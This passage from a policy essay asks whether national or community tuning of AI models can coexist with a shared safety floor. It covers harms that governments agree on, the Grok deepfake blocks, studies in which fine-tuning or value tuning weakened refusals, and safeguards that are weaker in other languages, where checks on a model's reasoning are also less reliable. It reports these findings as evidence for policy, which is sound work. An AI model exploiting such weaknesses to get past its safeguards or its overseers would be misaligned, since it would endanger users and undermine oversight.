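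A national citizens' assembly could have more authority, particularly if parliament had to respond to it. Its decision rule would matter as much as its membership. In country A, an assembly deciding by simple vote would choose the answer that recommends taking the mother in. An assembly using a rule that favoured its least satisfied member would probably choose an answer explaining both options, since each side would prefer that to hearing only the opposite recommendation. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of such rules, from those that seek the best average result to those that seek the best result for the worst-off person.

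Community-owned data suits groups that no national majority represents. Canadian First Nations developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession, which give communities authority over information about them. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has shown that such a project can work on a modest scale. It collected more than 300 hours of labelled Māori speech in ten days in 2018, used it to build speech recognition, and kept control of the recordings. The Inuktitut material in Canada's Heritage Lab follows a similar idea.

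Mukherjee and Mathew acknowledge that community control over pretraining a large model would need huge investment and has not yet happened. They recommend that native speakers instead write principles for developers to use in post-training. Communities could then shape an existing model for far less money, but they would still depend on its supplier.

Mukherjee and Mathew also warn that authoritarian governments could use the same method to enforce conformity. They reply that a single Western standard creates the resentment that authoritarians exploit, but they give no evidence for this, and even if they are right, it would not help a dissident whose only assistant follows the official principles. Small communities can restrict their members too. If elders control the only collection of texts in a language, they can leave out women or converts who disagree. Kymlicka's test therefore applies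 to community models as well as national ones.

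## Whether safety rules would divide along national lines

Some refusals protect people in every country. If a chatbot tuned to one country's values helped someone make a nerve agent, it would endanger people far beyond that country. A safety floor is a minimum set of safeguards that every version of a model keeps, whatever its national tuning. A floor that all countries could accept would have to leave out much of what individual governments call harmful, because other governments disagree.

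### Which harms governments agree on

The table sorts some requests by how national laws treat them. "Unsettled" means many countries are still writing the rules, or the same request can be useful or dangerous depending on who makes it.

| A user asks for | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help making a chemical or biological weapon | Mostly alike | A 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to outlaw this for private groups |
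| Sexual images of children | Mostly alike | More than 170 states have joined a UN protocol that requires them to punish this |
| A joke about a prophet | Different | Pew Research Center counted 79 countries with blasphemy laws in 2019 |
| Advice for a same-sex couple | Different | About 65 states criminalise gay sex, while almost 40 allow same-sex marriage |
| An essay denying the Holocaust | Different | A crime in Germany, legal in the United States |
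| Criticism of a ruler | Different | Thailand can jail people for up to 15 years for insulting the king, while most democracies protect such criticism |
| Sexual images of an adult who hasn't consented | Unsettled | Many countries have recently passed laws against them |
| Flaws in a piece of software | Unsettled | The answer helps both the programmer who repairs them and the thief |
| A list of military targets | Unsettled | The UN has no treaty on autonomous weapons |

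Governments agree most easily when they lose nothing by agreeing. No ruler benefits when a private citizen can make a pathogen, and an outbreak would not stop at the border. Criticism of a ruler, by contrast, mainly threatens that ruler. OpenAI's red lines include terrorism, which almost any government will condemn, but also persecution and mass surveillance, which some governments practise.

Even a ban that states agree on needs a narrow definition. A rule on chemical weapons should stop a model from explaining how to make sarin, but should still let it discuss who used sarin in Syria in 2013, which the Russian government disputes.

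### What film classification suggests

Film boards have long agreed on a few bans and differed widely on everything else. In 2015 France let 12-year-olds see *Fifty Shades of Grey*, Britain restricted it to adults, and Malaysia banned it. Several Muslim-majority countries refused to show *Lightyear*, a family cartoon, in 2022 because two women kiss in it. National judgements also change. Ireland banned *Monty Python's Life of Brian* in 1980 for mocking religion and lifted the ban in 1987.

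Nearly every country bans sexual images of children, but the scope of the ban is disputed. In 1997, a judge in Oklahoma ruled that a scene in *The Tin Drum*, a German film that won an Oscar in 1980, was child pornography, and police then collected copies from video shops and homes. Japan's ban covers images of real children but not manga, whereas Britain has also made it a crime to possess some drawn images.

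Games and apps offer a closer precedent for AI. Through the International Age Rating Coalition, a developer answers one questionnaire about content such as violence, sex and gambling, and the system produces separate ratings for Germany, Brazil, Australia and other places. The countries share a description of the product but judge it by their own standards. AI testers could similarly run one set of tests on a model and let each country set its own pass mark, except for the few harms covered by the floor. The comparison is imperfect because a developer knows what is in a finished game, while nobody can list everything a model might write.

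### Agreement over Grok

The dispute over xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 shows how quickly governments can act on a harm they all recognise. Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) reports that they were the first countries to block it. Indonesian officials had found no effective safeguards against making pornographic images from real photos of Indonesian residents, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Malaysia's regulator had already warned xAI, whose safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after the event. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January.

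The three governments appealed to digital safety, people's rights and the duties of platforms, as RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, pointed out. Indonesia bans pornography altogether, so it could have based its case on public morals. The grounds they chose made their complaint easy for others to share. Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations in the same month, although pornography involving consenting adults is legal in most of Europe. Governments with opposite views on sexual morality could agree because they were objecting to the lack of consent and the abuse of children.

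The blocks were short. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by 26 January, when ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that the authorities would keep a close watch on the platform. Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would restore access "conditionally", after the social network X, which includes Grok, promised to obey Indonesian law (*Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, a news agency report carried by SpaceDaily, 2026). So the governments got new restrictions through separate dealings with one company, but they did not set up a common test for checking whether the restrictions worked or for assessing the next image generator.

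### Whether safeguards survive national tuning

Even if a government and a company agree on minimum safety rules, retraining the model can remove some of the protection. Developers usually add safeguards in post-training, and national tuning often changes the model afterwards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which further training on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards. Screening the examples for harmful content would not prevent this, because they contain none. The Thai and Nordic adaptations of Llama that Chae and colleagues tested also had weaker safeguards than the original.

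Tuning a model's values may itself add risks. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 2 model on 154 value profiles. They took 140 from real people in the European Social Survey and made up the other 14, each of which rated one value or group of values as important and the rest as unimportant. They gave the models 3,000 toxic sentence openings to complete. The probability of a toxic completion averaged 30.9% for the value-tuned models, compared with 17.0% for the untuned one. Only five of the more than 8,000 training texts scored as even potentially toxic, so openly offensive examples don't explain the increase.

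The kinds of harmful answers a model produced varied with the values it emphasized. Models that gave more weight to hedonism produced more harmful answers about sex and physical injury. Those that gave more weight to power produced more hate speech but fewer harmful answers about deception and violence. Even universalism, which covers tolerance and protection for all people, was associated with more harmful answers to requests involving deception. A ministry therefore can't assume that promoting a respectable value in a model will have only good effects.

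The result is weaker evidence about safeguards than it looks. In the three categories where Choi and colleagues compared responses to plainly harmful instructions, the value-tuned models scored slightly lower for harm than the untuned model, which already scored badly. The model is also from 2023, and all the tests were in English. The experiment does show that the effects of value tuning vary by subject, so a single overall safety score could hide them.

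*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and found that tuning can also make a model safer. The researchers trained eight versions of three open-weight models to express one of 15 traits, added an instruction to express it, and gave each model about 500 harmful requests. Honesty, empathy and respect for the law raised the rate of refusals. Violence and deception lowered it, and creativity lowered it even more. Comparing creativity with violence is a little unfair, because the researchers had about 31,000 training examples for creativity and only 637 for violence, which the models hardly learned to express. Still, an education ministry might well ask for a trait like creativity.

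The training barely changed the same models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge. A ministry that tested its tuned model only on exam questions would therefore miss a change in the model's safeguards.

With the right training, models can probably reflect local values and still meet a common minimum standard of safety. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) tested models that answer in the character of a particular kind of person, which can make their answers more harmful. Fine-tuning them on examples that reflect shared "global citizenship" values reduced the harm in all the models while keeping the answers fairly faithful to the character. The ordinary models were safer still, but only because they ignored the character. Personas differ from nations, but a government that wanted a model both recognisably local and as cautious as the original would face the same trade-off.

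### Safeguards in other languages

A model's minimum safety standards can also be weaker in one language than in another without any national tuning. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises recent work in which judgements of whether content was safe shifted sharply between translations into twelve Indian languages. Checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers, a common way to catch bad behaviour, also became less reliable across dissimilar languages.

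*IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models on 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, which produced 60,000 answers to assess. Most countries don't have a team that could repeat this work after every model update. If a company reports its safety results only in English, many of its users may not have the safeguards it describes.

Local knowledge is one of the better arguments for giving national bodies a part in AI safety. Testers who live in a country know its insults, its slang for drugs and the rumours that have led to violence there. An outsider with a translated list of English questions would miss many of these. But a country could test a foreign model such as ChatGPT in its own language without building a rival to it.

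### How "safety" comes to mean something else

If each country decides what counts as safe, some will include obedience to the government. China's safety standard for generative AI, for example, also protects the national image. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes it easy to treat a threat to the government as a safety problem. Governments can also stretch labels that sound universal, such as "extremist". Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist in November 2023, so under a shared rule against helping extremists, Russian officials could demand that a model refuse to advise a gay teenager.

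Writers with no wish to defend censorship also link safety to national rules. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) counts AI safety frameworks among the eight layers of a country's AI sovereignty and wants them to ensure alignment with "domestic governance standards". He mainly wants countries to have rigorous standards of their own so that they can adopt open models without exposing their critical infrastructure. But a government whose standards protect the president could use the same wording.

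A state may also be lenient with a national champion it has funded. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the European Union's AI Act, partly to protect young firms such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The final law still included binding rules. A state that both owns the developer and judges its model, as Russia would with Sber's GigaChat, has an even stronger motive for leniency.

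There are also too many models for researchers to test them all. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family alone. An institute that could test 200 models a year would need 500 years to test that many, so researchers have to choose, which leaves gaps. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with a census of small models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and selected 14 for its main study after a review of the top-scoring models' documentation. The paper acknowledges that this favours models with public documentation. An undocumented version may well be less safe, since a developer who doesn't describe a model may not have tested it either.

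Testers can reduce the backlog by starting with the most widely used versions. This would work for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but it would work badly for weapons, because a determined person could use a single obscure model to help build one.

### When variety helps

Having many models also limits the damage from any one model's mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day. Relying on a single chatbot would carry a similar risk.

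Whether countries are safer using different AI models depends on the kind of failure. Suppose any model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If ten countries use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all ten have the flaw. If they use ten independently built models, the chance that all ten have it is almost zero, but the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Ten models are better if the flaw is recommending a wrong drug dose, because a doctor in one country can notice that the other models disagree, but worse if the flaw is helping with a biological weapon, because an attacker can try all ten and the consequences could reach everyone.

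The calculation also assumes that the models fail independently, but many national models are built on the same base model. A flaw in Qwen, for example, could reach most of the leading Russian models. Countries that adapt the same open-weight model may therefore be less protected from shared mistakes than they expect, and each adaptation could still weaken the safeguards separately.

This is a reason, apart from the politics, to keep the shared minimum rules strict and few. Countries need the same safeguards where one weak model endangers people everywhere, but their rules can differ where a bad answer mostly harms the people who chose the model, provided those people can use another one.

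### What states have agreed so far

No treaty lists what an AI model must refuse. The weapons treaties and the protocol on child abuse require states to punish people, and most of them predate chatbots. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no technical minimum.

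The most practical cooperation is in testing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested models together in ten languages. They wanted to know whether safeguards hold across languages and kinds of harm, and whether an AI judge can replace human assessors. Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages, and both people and an AI model graded the answers. The participants gained a common method, but none has to act on a bad result.

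The Paris Call of November 2026 is broader and more political. Six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups signed it at first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A later list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but no longer lists Japan's Sakana AI.

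The signatories promise to work on common evaluations for the most advanced models, focusing on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise a way to shut down models within their control. A short list of minimum safety rules would cover similar subjects, and the text does not mention blasphemy or public morals.

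The Paris Call, however, sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, though the US treasury secretary joined the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. South Korea, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which all have their own models, are also missing from the Dutch government's list.

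Two clauses matter especially for national tuning. One commits the signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which lets each state define safety. Bahrain, for instance, can imprison people for insulting its king, and nothing in the clause stops it from calling a ban on such insults a safety standard. In the other, the signatories acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models, but ask only that developers recognise the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of openness.

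The United Nations wants wider agreement on AI safety. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for "common baselines" for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

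Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so someone else will have to pursue this. Prime Minister Mia Mottley, who hosted the summit, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The main difficulty is that a common baseline would have to limit those terms somewhere.

### Which parts of a floor could last

Refusals to help with biological and chemical weapons, or to produce sexual images of children, are the most likely to be shared across countries. Nearly every state already punishes people who do these things, and a government gives up no power over public opinion by applying the same rule to a model. A ban on sexual images of real people made without their consent could soon be shared too, since the Grok episode united governments that agree on little else about sex.

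Shared test methods and reports of serious incidents also look fairly durable. Countries can use the same tests without sharing a pass mark, as they do with age ratings, and this saves each country money. The main threat is secrecy, because governments are least willing to publish the results that other countries most need, such as how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

Promises to keep advanced AI under human control are more fragile. Hardly any government opposes the aim, but without an agreed limit nobody can tell when a developer has broken the promise. A state that thinks it is behind a rival also has a reason to interpret the promise loosely. Shared rules against hate speech, extremism or misinformation are the least likely to last, because if the wording is vague enough for every government to sign, each can enforce its own version.

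Even if countries agree that models should refuse certain requests, a retrained copy may no longer refuse them. A shared minimum standard would need to require anyone who changes a model to test it again, in the languages its users speak, before offering it to the public. That rule could bind ministries, foreign companies and national champions, because they are easy to find. It would do much less about modified copies on private computers, so the most dangerous capabilities may need safeguards before a developer releases a model's parameters.
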